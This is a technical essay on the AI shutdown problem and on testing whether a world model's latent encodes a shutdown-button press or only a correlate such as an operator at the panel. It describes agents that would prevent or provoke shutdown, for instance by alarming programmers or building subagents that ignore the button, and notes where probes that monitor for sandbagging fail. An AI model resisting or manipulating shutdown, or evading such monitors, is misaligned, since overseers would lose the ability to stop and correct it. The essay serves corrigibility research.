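# Testing whether a neural world model uses a representation of its shutdown event or only encodes a correlate of it

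## Why the button press has to be found inside a learned model

The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that stops when its operators press a shutdown button and has no incentive either to prevent the press or to cause it. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned network that predicts how observations, rewards or hidden states will unfold given the agent's actions. Some proposed solutions edit a single variable in those predictions, fixing whether the button is down, and have the agent plan on that basis. An engineer who wants to build such an agent must first find the part of the network that represents the shutdown event, which is the press itself as it happens in the world. The engineer can easily find a part that represents a correlate instead, meaning a variable that goes along with the press in the data but is not the press, such as an operator walking up to the control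 panel.

### The problem on paper

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard formal statement. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent receives one observation, o, before taking a second action, a₂. A subset of the possible observations is called Press, and the programmers have pressed the button exactly when o is in that subset. The model assumes that this subset is given.

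The programmers supply two utility functions, which assign numerical scores to outcomes. U_N scores ordinary work and U_S rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to apply U_N when o lies outside Press and U_S when it lies inside. Soares and colleagues prove that if shutting down then scores too low, the agent will give up something it values to make a press less likely. They also prove that if it scores too high, the agent will give up something it values to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers on purpose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates Elliott Thornley's more general theorem that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only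 about the resulting prospects and not about whether it tampered with the button.

Utility indifference is an attempt to remove both incentives. It adds a correction term to U_S:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | o ∉ Press; a₁] − E[U_S | o ∈ Press; a₁]

The first part of the correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so the agent will not give up any U_N, however little, to change the probability of a press. But the agent also chooses its first action as if a press had probability zero. Soares and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, it expects 10, because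 with the arm in place "no press" means heads, and the correction gives the agent the no-press average even after a press. Soares and colleagues suggest that using counterfactual reasoning instead of conditional probabilities might fix this. They are less hopeful about a second defect, which is that the agent will not give up any utility to make sure that the machines it builds also obey the button.

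### Setting the button by fiat

The counterfactual version uses the do-operator from causal modelling. To evaluate a plan under do(button = pressed), one sets the button variable to "pressed", cuts its links to whatever normally determines it, and works out the downstream effects. The coin trick then no longer helps, because under do(button = unpressed) the arm has no influence on the button and the coin stays fair, so any effort spent on the arm is wasted.

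One design of this kind splits the agent into two subagents. The first maximises ordinary utility under do(button = unpressed), and the second maximises shutdown utility under do(button = pressed). The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree on it, and otherwise takes a default action. Neither subagent has an incentive to manipulate the button, since each plans as though nothing in the world affected whether it is pressed. The second subagent can also veto building helpers that would resist shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, say that an earlier method along these lines, causal indifference, has the same two advantages over utility indifference: the agent prepares to follow a shutdown instruction and avoids creating subagents that ignore one. They add that causal indifference does not give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed.

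All of this assumes that someone can identify the button variable. This is easy in a causal diagram, because whoever drew it labelled the nodes. Carey and Everitt have separate nodes for the human's request and the agent's actual shutdown, so they can define obedience by intervening on the request alone. Authors who consider real agents are more cautious. The forum post *Stop button* intervenes on whether a human wants to press the button, and says that the world model must be modular enough for someone to identify that variable. Its author expects the model to be a deep network with learned dynamics and is unsure how to substitute the variable there. He or she suggests training one model of physics and another of people, then replacing the model of people. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, acknowledges that defining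 the channel precisely will be difficult in any practical application.

Some agent designs don't require finding the button press in a learned model. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent with a function stop_pressed(s) that checks the real environment for a press and halts the agent if it finds one. The imagined world in which the agent plans has no such mechanism, so a press there changes nothing and the agent has no direct reason to prevent it. However, the agent never plans for being stopped, and Holtman grants that any subagent it builds is unlikely to contain the stopping mechanism. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead changes the agent's goal, and claims that this method also suits agents without a world model. The press has to be located in designs where the agent should use a learned model to foresee a shutdown and prepare for it.

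### What a learned model contains

A learned world model has no node labeled "button". *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) builds on Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn by imagining future trajectories in a world model, and lists Atari games, Minecraft and robot locomotion among Dreamer's successes. Such a model carries forward a vector of internal activations from step to step and uses it to make its next prediction. This vector, or a part of it, is called a latent; the whole vector is also called a latent state. Training shapes the vector to make predictions accurate, but does not require any one coordinate to represent any one thing.

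The button's signal to the robot's computer can be wrong about whether the button was pressed, for example when a wire breaks or a display sticks, so editing that signal in the input is not a substitute for editing the latent. An agent that plans around a false reading on the wire is planning for a faulty wire. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the same problem with a camera. Some action sequences tamper with the camera so that the predicted picture looks fine when the predicted world is not, and the model may hold the information that someone interfered without showing it in the picture. ARC calls the core difficulty one of learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Holtman faces a version of this problem too. Where the learned model is almost a black box, he has its designer supply a function that extracts predicted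 sensor readings from the model's states, and he does not promise that anything beyond those readings will be easy to interpret. Only a "white box" model, such as an explicit list of physical objects with their positions, would let an engineer inspect the predicted world directly.

The usual tool for looking inside a latent is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled variable from frozen latents, meaning that the world model does not change while the probe learns. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted such probes to two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, with the true positions of ball and paddle taken from the console's memory. One of them, IRIS, turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. A linear probe on its activations in Breakout recovered the ball's horizontal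 position with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the paddle's position, R² was over 0.99, but a probe on the raw pixels did just as well. The pixel probe failed completely on the ball, so IRIS had made the ball's position linearly readable in a way that the image did not.

A variable is decodable if a probe can recover it from the latent, whether or not the model uses it. It is causally used if changing its representation within its natural range, while holding the rest of the latent fixed, changes the model's predictions as a change in the variable should. For example, if the representation of a ball's position is changed, the predicted ball should appear in the new place. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more. He interprets this as evidence of use,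 but it is weak evidence by this definition because he measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to where the edit should have put it.

Information that can be decoded from a system often has little effect on what the system does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the distinction between decodable information and used information as a basic principle and draw a parallel with neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Many task variables were linearly decodable from its latents, but removing the directions the probes had found had about the same effect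 as removing random ones.

World models show this gap too. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working variants of a model on PushT, a simulated pushing task. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03 in R², while their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied three world models of a simulated running cheetah. A probe could read the torso's speed from their latents with an R² of about 0.6. But when Vakalis changed the actions and had the models predict five steps ahead, their predictions of the effect on that speed were worse than predicting no effect. Five models of another design did not fail as badly, so the result does not hold for all world models, but it shows that a probe can read a variable's current value from a latent even when the model predicts the variable's future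 wrongly.

### The warehouse robot

The running example is a warehouse robot that moves pallets. A world model trained on its logs predicts the robot's next camera and motor readings. Four yes-or-no variables matter.

| Variable | Meaning | Place in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| B | someone presses the shutdown button | causes S |
| O | an operator is at the panel | usually accompanies B; does not itself cut the power |
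| A | the alarm is on | usually accompanies B; does not itself cut the power |
| S | motor power cuts out at the next step | follows from B |

An engineer trains a probe for B and finds a direction in the latent that predicts presses with 99 per cent accuracy. If O and B agree in 99 per cent of the logged steps, a direction that encodes only O would score just as well.

If it does encode O, the engineer could be making either of two errors, which have different consequences. One is that the latent may encode a correlate that the model does not use to predict shutdown. Writing "pressed" into that latent leaves the motors running in the model's predictions, so a subagent that is supposed to plan for a shutdown plans for normal operation. An engineer who checks the predictions after the edit will catch this error.

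The other possibility is a used correlate, a latent that drives the model's shutdown predictions but encodes a correlate of the press instead of the press itself. Operators at the panel are usually about to press the button, so a good predictor will tend to forecast a power cut when it detects an operator there. Setting this latent to "operator present" makes the model predict that the power will go off, as it would if the latent encoded the press. Even an interchange intervention, which copies part of the latent from one run into another, can't distinguish a used correlate from a representation of the press if the press (B) and the operator's presence (O) agree in both runs.

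Using a correlate in place of the button press does harm when the correlate appears before the press. Humans reach for a button before they press it, sometimes several turns before, and the agent can also observe their reasons, such as lightning having just struck it. A sensible robot that sees an operator walking towards the panel would put its pallet down somewhere safe, but it should not try to delay the operator. The robot therefore has to keep using the sighting as evidence, and only the press should be outside its control.

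Even an edit in the right place can make the agent choose badly. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin flip before making either a paperclip or a staple, and someone then presses the button if and only if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and anything else is worth nothing. Making paperclips on heads and staples on tails earns 2.5 on average. But an agent that evaluates its plans by setting the button's state by intervention, at even odds, ignores what the coin reveals about the button. It values following the coin at 1.25 and always making paperclips at 1.5, so it always makes paperclips and earns 1 less on average. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes a worse result of cutting the button off from its causes. In the imagined world where the button stays unpressed, humans who want the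 agent stopped will try something else, such as bombs in the post's example, and the agent comes to prefer policies that keep them from doing so.

A design that avoided these faults would have to condition on the precursor and intervene on the press. This is possible only if the latent encodes the two in separate places and the engineer knows which is which. If the engineer edits O instead, the edit overwrites the sighting of the operator, which the robot should respond to. It also makes the robot plan as though its actions could not affect who stands at the panel, when the link that should have been cut is the robot's influence on the press. That influence is still in the model, so the robot might still see an advantage in leaving a pallet against the button's cover.

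## Stating the causal hypothesis and collecting episodes that can refute it

Before training any probe, the engineer should write down what the model should predict if a candidate latent represents the shutdown event. For instance, changing that latent should cut the predicted motor power, but changing the latent for the operator should not. Causal graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, are a convenient way to write this down. The engineer should draw every graph that fits the logs, including the ones they hope are wrong.

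### Rival graphs for the warehouse

In the press graph, an operator walks to the panel (O) and presses the button (B), which cuts the power (S) and sets off the alarm (A). Its arrows are O → B → S and B → A. In the alarm graph, the alarm goes on first. It brings an operator to the panel and separately leads to the press, which cuts the power, so the arrows are A → O, A → B and B → S. The operator's arrival and the press are then correlated, although neither causes the other. These two graphs describe the warehouse, while the operator shortcut describes the network. The network forecasts the power cut from O alone, whatever actually causes the cut, so O is a used correlate.

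Suppose the wheels receive a constant command to drive forward with a pallet, and the model also predicts a reward for deliveries. The table gives the predicted power state under each graph. When the predicted power goes off, predicted motion should drop to zero and predicted reward should stop. Otherwise, both should continue.

| Change | Press graph | Alarm graph | Operator shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
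| Press the button, holding O and A fixed | power off | power off | no change |
| Bring an operator to the panel, holding B and A fixed | no change | no change | power off |
| Turn on the alarm, holding B and O fixed | no change | no change | no change |
| Turn on the alarm, letting B and O respond | no change | power off after the press | power off if an operator comes |

The press graph and the alarm graph differ only in the last row, and an agent designer could safely set B under either one. The first two rows detect the shortcut, but they apply only to forecasts of the next step. An operator at the panel is a good reason to forecast a power cut several steps ahead, so a distant forecast that responds to O does not refute any hypothesis.

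The observations must also be frequent enough to show the order of events. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) simulated six objects in a ring, each affecting the next, and tried to recover the causal links from the order in which the objects responded. With one stage of the process per observation, they scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false links. The score fell to 0.549 with two stages per observation and 0.337 with four, while the model's prediction error hardly changed. If two transitions fit between observations, a chain in which O causes B and B causes S produces the same data as a fork in which O causes both. A camera that records one frame every ten seconds could leave the warehouse engineer unable to distinguish the two.

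### Eight kinds of episode

Crossing the three variables gives eight cells.

| B | O | A | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | ordinary emergency stop |
| yes | yes | no | operator presses during a drill with the siren disconnected |
| yes | no | yes | alarm on, remote-controlled plunger presses the button |
| yes | no | no | plunger presses, siren disconnected, nobody near |
| no | yes | yes | operator answers the alarm and leaves the button alone |
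| no | yes | no | operator cleans the panel |
| no | no | yes | false alarm, nobody comes |
| no | no | no | ordinary work |

Six of the eight cells contain separating episodes, in which the press disagrees with at least one correlate. With equal numbers of episodes in every cell, O agrees with B in exactly half of the whole set, so a model that forecasts the power cut from O alone would be wrong in 50 per cent of the set's episodes, compared with 1 per cent of the logged steps. Later tests can reuse the set to grade probes on the separating episodes and to swap latents between separating pairs.

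The plunger has to move the real button, because a latent for the press should not respond to a radio command that cuts the power by another route. The plunger is also a new correlate, so it should be in view in all eight cells and sometimes extend without touching the button. A few episodes in which a circuit breaker trips would separate the press from power loss in general. The wire from the button to the robot's computer is another possible confound, and adding a broken wire as a fourth factor would double the design to sixteen cells.

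Within each combination of O and A, the engineer should match every pressed episode with an unpressed one that is otherwise the same. Episodes that just happened to contain no press are a poor comparison because they may also differ in state, goals or noise, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out. A simulator allows exact pairs. Resani and Shi save its complete state, including that of the random-number generator, and run it forward twice, changing only the first action. For the robot, the plunger would hit the button in one run and stop just short in the other.

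Many simulators let the user restore only some of their variables. *FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such resets and replayed 1,210 recorded starting points to measure the mismatch. At each prediction horizon, 95 per cent of the replays differed from the original by less than 0.15 of the task's success tolerance. In a real warehouse no two trials share the same noise, so the engineer needs many trials per cell and should choose by coin flip which ones include a press.

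Even in a carefully designed dataset, the way the samples were drawn can reveal the label. In the first version of one of Resani and Shi's benchmarks, the sampling alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.834, where 0.5 is chance. After they rebuilt the benchmark with exact balance, the AUROC was 0.50. The warehouse engineer can run the same check by trying to predict B from the robot's starting position, its load and the time of day.

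### When the training logs hardly ever separate the variables

The factorial set tests a finished model, but the logs used to train that model may contain almost nothing from six of the set's cells. Researchers in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions, encountered the effects of such gaps early. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly even though it fits the demonstrations well.

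They reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several control tasks. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out expert moves better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. To fix this, they treated each of the n input variables as either a cause of the expert's action or not, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They trained one network to act under any of these graphs, then tried different graphs in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. In two simple tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of episodes.

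The method needs each variable to have its own coordinate. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the coordinates with a random rotation, the reward in one task fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in a version that asked the expert for advice. A world model's latent is more like the rotated input, since nothing in training gives the press its own coordinate. Later work has not produced a general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists many instances of causal confusion, each addressed by its own fix or by the resource-intensive remedy of consulting the expert during training, and finds no fix that has been shown to transfer to another instance.

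The model may never have formed a distinct press variable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on objects whose colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was less decodable than in an untrained network. The warehouse model is not a classifier, but its images also contain one feature that is much easier to see than the other. An operator in a bright vest fills a good part of the picture, while the button moves a centimetre. If the two nearly always go together, training puts little pressure on the network to represent the button. A search may then find no latent for the press because none exists.

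Separating episodes are also unusual inputs. The model may forecast a remote press badly because the whole scene lies outside its training data, and that error would be little evidence about B. To check for this, the engineer can compare the model's errors in separating and ordinary episodes on things the press should not affect, such as shelves and parked pallets. If those errors are also larger in a separating episode, that episode is weak evidence. An operator who stands at the panel without pressing is usually a better test than a plunger, because every part of the scene appears in the training data.

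### What interventions in the training data can add

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a standard result of causal inference for world models: a model trained only to predict what happened need not learn what would have happened under other actions, unless it gets interventions or extra assumptions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, put a number on the gap. They take ρ to be the smallest variance, in any direction, that actions still have once the state is known. For any small excess error δ on the logged behaviour, they show that some predictor has exactly that error there and an error of

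δ / ρ

on a wider range of actions. If the actions contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ρ is 0.01 and the error can grow a hundredfold. If ρ is zero, the data cannot settle what other actions would do.

This result concerns what training permits, and a particular network may do better. It also assumes that the observations determine the full state and that the state evolves linearly with Gaussian noise, and a button violates the second assumption. The lesson still applies to the warehouse. If operators press the button whenever they reach the panel and at no other time, the logs contain no variation in the press once O is known.

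Randomising some of the presses supplies that variation. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied world models that confuse physics with other agents' intentions, as when a model of driving attributes a car's acceleration to the car beside it and not to the green light. They sometimes replaced each agent's action with a random one. Prediction error under unfamiliar behaviour fell up to a hundredfold as the share of random actions rose, whereas more demonstrations with the same share made little difference. In the warehouse, if a fair coin flip settled one in ten decisions about whether to press, operators at the panel would press 95 per cent of the time instead of always, and the plunger would press 5 per cent of the time when nobody was there.

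Ghosh and colleagues assume that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the recorded actions. An operator who meant to stop the robot and also unplugged it would break that assumption if the unplugging wasn't recorded. Very high shares of random actions also did harm, and Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniform randomisation outside simulation without a separate safety layer. In a warehouse, a coin flip could forbid the operator from pressing the stop button during a real emergency, so the random trials belong in a simulator or a drill.

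Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that, under stronger assumptions, a model trained with their objective recovers each latent variable in its own coordinate, up to reordering and rescaling. The observations must determine the state, and 2d + 1 actions must affect the d variables in sufficiently different ways, so four variables would need nine such actions. Wheel commands do little to change whether someone presses a button, so the training data would have to include the plunger's commands as actions. The theorem also concerns continuous variables, whereas the button's state is binary.

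In their simulations, the average correlation between learned and true variables rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. It fell to 0.53 when they hid part of the state, as a camera that cannot see the button would. On one visual control task, a decoder recovered the state from an existing model's latent with an R² of 0.989, but the correlation for individual variables was only 0.485 because the latent mixed them together.

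In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume sparsity instead of using interventions. They prove that the variables that cause the demonstrated actions can be separated from the rest if the learned policy depends on no more latent variables than the true one and some further conditions hold. But the proof separates these variables only as a group, so the press and the operator could remain mixed within it. The press also belongs to the group only if the demonstrator reacted to it. Sparsity did not help Resani and Shi with a different problem, finding which variable an action directly affects. Their sparse model chose an irrelevant variable in every test case, and matched pairs raised its accuracy to 99.95 per cent.

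An engineer can continue training a finished model on matched pairs. When Resani and Shi did this in a simulated pushing task, errors in predicted effects fell by 8 to 13 per cent and ordinary prediction error changed by between −4 and +2 per cent. Training from scratch in the same way raised ordinary prediction error by about half. The retrained network may represent the press differently from the original, so the engineer has to repeat the tests on episodes that were not used in retraining.

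### Choosing the outputs to score

An edit to a latent can change thousands of predicted pixels, so the engineer has to decide which ones to measure. Predicted motor power at the next step is the most direct choice. Motion is less specific, because a robot also stops for a person in its path. Motion also can't distinguish a robot that has been shut down from one that was already parked, so both runs of a pair should receive the same command to drive. Reward is even less specific, because a dropped pallet also lowers it.

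*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) recommends generating twin sequences that diverge at one point and checking that unrelated parts of the scene do not change. Pressing the button in the model should not make the operator vanish or the shelves move in the predicted picture.

The engineer should choose these outputs, the number of steps ahead and the size of change that counts before looking at any result. With twenty independent outputs and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Different outputs can also support opposite conclusions. On one set of new episodes, Resani and Shi's method lowered the error in predicted effects by 11 per cent when they measured it in the latent, but the error was 3 per cent higher when they measured the block's physical displacement in the episodes where the block moved.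 For their main experiments, they wrote down hypotheses, thresholds and random seeds in advance, and they report where a drawback exceeded the limit they had set.

A similar split could occur in the warehouse if predicted power followed the press while predicted reward followed the operator. A planner that chose actions by predicted reward would still rely on the correlate, so for that planner the engineer should list reward beforehand as an output that must pass.

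## Training a probe and finding out what it reads

The factorial episodes can test a candidate latent, but the engineer first needs a candidate, and the usual source is a linear probe. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the latent h by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability that someone is pressing the button:

P(B = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts only w and b to fit the labelled steps. The trained weight vector w gives a direction in the latent that is easy to mistake for the model's own representation of the press.

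### Fitting the probe

In a transformer world model, each layer has its own activations, so the engineer can fit a probe at every layer, choose one using a development set, and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. The chosen layer must come before the model computes its power forecast, because editing activations after that point could not change the forecast.

The labels need exact timing because the robot stands still once the power is off, and a probe can then detect the stillness instead of the button press. The useful latents come from the one step at which the button is down and the motors are still running. The unpressed examples should come from the same step of the matched episodes.

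When the latent has thousands of coordinates and the training set contains few presses, a probe can fit that set perfectly by chance. Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty to the training loss, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Because the penalty discourages large weights, it also makes it harder for the probe to detect a press that moves the latent only slightly, which requires a large weight. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance only partly helps, because a coordinate can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the press.

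Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, avoid this by splitting the data by complete episodes, with 80 per cent of them used for training. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) applies the same idea to text by keeping each sentence template on one side of the split. In the warehouse, both members of a matched pair belong on the same side, and it would be wise to hold out a few operators altogether.

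Raw accuracy flatters a probe for a rare event. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, scores probes by recovery,

(accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. If nobody is pressing the button in 99 per cent of steps, a probe with 99.5 per cent accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5.

### Why the fit prefers the operator

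None of these precautions stops a probe from reading a correlate. Suppose the latent has just two coordinates. The first encodes the press faintly and the second encodes the operator clearly:

h₁ = B + noise with standard deviation 1
h₂ = O + noise with standard deviation 0.2

B and O each equal 1 in half the episodes, and they agree in 95 per cent of them. To keep the arithmetic short, fit B by least squares instead of logistic regression and count any prediction above 0.5 as a press. The weights then solve two equations:

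1.25 w₁ + 0.225 w₂ = 0.25
0.225 w₁ + 0.29 w₂ = 0.225

On the left, 1.25 and 0.29 are the variances of h₁ and h₂, and 0.225 is their covariance. In each variance, 0.25 comes from the coordinate's yes-or-no variable and the rest from noise. The right-hand sides are the covariances of h₁ and h₂ with B. The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.07 and w₂ ≈ 0.72, so the probe for the press relies mostly on h₂, which encodes the operator.

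| Training episodes | w₁ (press) | w₂ (operator) | Accuracy where B and O agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and O agree in 95% | 0.07 | 0.72 | 99.3% | 2.1% |
| B and O independent | 0.20 | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |

On episodes like those in its training set, the first probe scores about 94.5 per cent overall. The second scores 69 per cent everywhere, because it relies only on h₁, which is noisy. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy on the logs would therefore choose the wrong probe.

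More logs of the same kind would not help, because the weights depend on the variances and covariances, not on the number of episodes. Exchanging the two noise levels, so that the latent encodes the press clearly and the operator faintly, changes the weights to 0.84 for the press and 0.03 for the operator. Least squares gives more weight to whichever coordinate gives the cleaner prediction, whether or not it encodes the cause. With the original noise levels, a probe that used h₂ alone would lose only about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, so the press coordinate is almost superfluous. If an operator arrives and nothing else changes, the first probe's score rises by 0.72 on average, whereas a press with nobody at the panel raises it by 0.07.

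### Using a correlate that adds no accuracy

In this example the operator coordinate made the probe more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlate even when doing so does not improve its accuracy. They assume that the concept and the correlate occupy separate coordinates, and that a probe could classify every training example correctly from the concept's coordinates alone. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Under mild conditions, logistic regression trained for long enough on such data approaches the same solution.

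A "clean" probe would use the concept's coordinates alone. Kumar and colleagues show that if the correlate's coordinates can also separate the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary, the max-margin probe will give them some weight. For example, suppose the press coordinate is +3 for a clear press and +1 for a faint one, with −3 and −1 for clear and faint cases of no press. The operator coordinate is +1 when an operator is at the panel and −1 when nobody is, and its sign matches the press coordinate's in every faint case and differs in every clear one. The press coordinate alone classifies every episode correctly with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally also classifies every episode correctly and gives the largest possible margin, √2 (about 1.41). The max-margin probe therefore weights the operator as heavily as the press. A faint press with nobody at the panel, which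 the training data did not include, would fall exactly on its boundary.

Kumar and colleagues then tested real classifiers. In one experiment the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words, which often go with contradiction. They trained a classifier that did not use negation, then repeatedly removed the directions that probes for negation had found. The classifier would have kept its accuracy if the probes had detected only negation, but its accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero correlation they tried. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent whenever the concept and the task were correlated. In a synthetic task it fell to chance even without a correlation, so correlated labels are not the only reason that removing these directions can reduce accuracy.

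They also propose a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier with a clean one on the examples where the correlation breaks. For a probe it is

|1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of a clean probe|

with both accuracies measured where the concept and the correlate disagree. The clean probe comes from training on examples in which the correlate has a single value. In the two-coordinate example the score is |1 − 0.021/0.691|, or about 0.97, where 0 would mean that the probe does as well as the clean one.

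### Evidence from language models

Most recent experiments on this problem use language models, whose inputs researchers can easily rewrite. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) compared many equally accurate probes on two models, with seven and nine billion parameters. In one of four settings, the probes predicted whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the correlate was whether it praised the food. In another, they distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the correlate. Klein made the target and correlate agree in 90 per cent of the training texts, then edited test texts to change only the correlate.

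On the restaurant reviews, nine probes for one of the models were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Rewriting only the remarks about food moved these probes' "service" scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Editing gender moved the occupation scores of equivalent probes by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Across settings, the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to the correlate ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so a higher AUROC did not reliably indicate lower sensitivity.

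The training data accounted for most of this. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein resampled the reviews to correlate the two, the probes learned the correlation, and training on uncorrelated data mostly removed the effect. In the restaurant reviews, however, some sensitivity to food remained after uncorrelated training. The models' directions for service and food overlapped there, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83. A balanced training set corrects a probe's reliance on a correlate, but it cannot separate two variables that the model stores along similar directions.

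*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crosses a prompt's purpose with its layout, much as the warehouse engineer crosses B and O. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect whether a language model represents that it is being tested. They used benchmark questions as tests and user chats as ordinary use, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in that layout, the usual kind of probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. It classified none of the test prompts written as casual conversation as tests. A new probe trained on all four combinations misclassified 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and classified every casual test prompt correctly.

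The second probe may still rely on something other than testing. All of Devbunova's ordinary prompts came from one collection of user chats and none of the test prompts did. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the collection, because crossing two factors controls only for those two. The same problem would arise in the warehouse if the engineer staged all the plunger presses on one afternoon.

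Removing a correlate statistically does not replace testing on episodes where the correlate and the shutdown event occur separately. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks. Each benchmark covered one type of reasoning: deductive, inductive or abductive (choosing the best explanation). A probe on a 14-billion-parameter model identified the type with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then subtracted from the latents everything that could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, against 33.3 per cent for chance, and they concluded that format explained the whole result.

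But each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so subtracting a benchmark's average effect also subtracted the average effect of its reasoning type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. The experiment shows that the original 100 per cent accuracy was uninformative, but it doesn't show what the latents encode. Subtracting the effect of O would be equally uninformative if B and O agreed in every warehouse episode.

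Another way to test a probe is to remove the evidence it may rely on. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studies probes that monitor language models for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals the behaviour, for instance through a system prompt that asks for it or reasoning that mentions it. When the researchers filtered out those passages, AUROC fell by between 8 and 38 points, depending on the setting. Part of that fall could be because filtering leaves the probe less text to work with, so they also trained models to show the behaviours without putting them into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 (practically chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

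A probe can remain partly accurate when surface cues mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, on three dimensions. On the main test, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.02 per cent of the time, compared with 83.26 per cent for a classifier that saw only which words occurred. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.45 per cent and the word-based classifier to 38.64 per cent. The probe evidently used information in the latent beyond the wording, but it also relied on the wording. A probe for the press could similarly rely on both the press and its correlates, and its overall accuracy would not show how much it relied on each.

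### Encoded without being needed

Even if a probe does read the press, the model may not use what the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, because it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences, using a small neural network as the probe. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.79 per cent of the time, compared with 82.93 per cent when the network's training sentences had mixed tenses.

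Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, tense accuracy for the same architecture fell to about 63 per cent, still above chance and about the same for both training sets. In a synthetic task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

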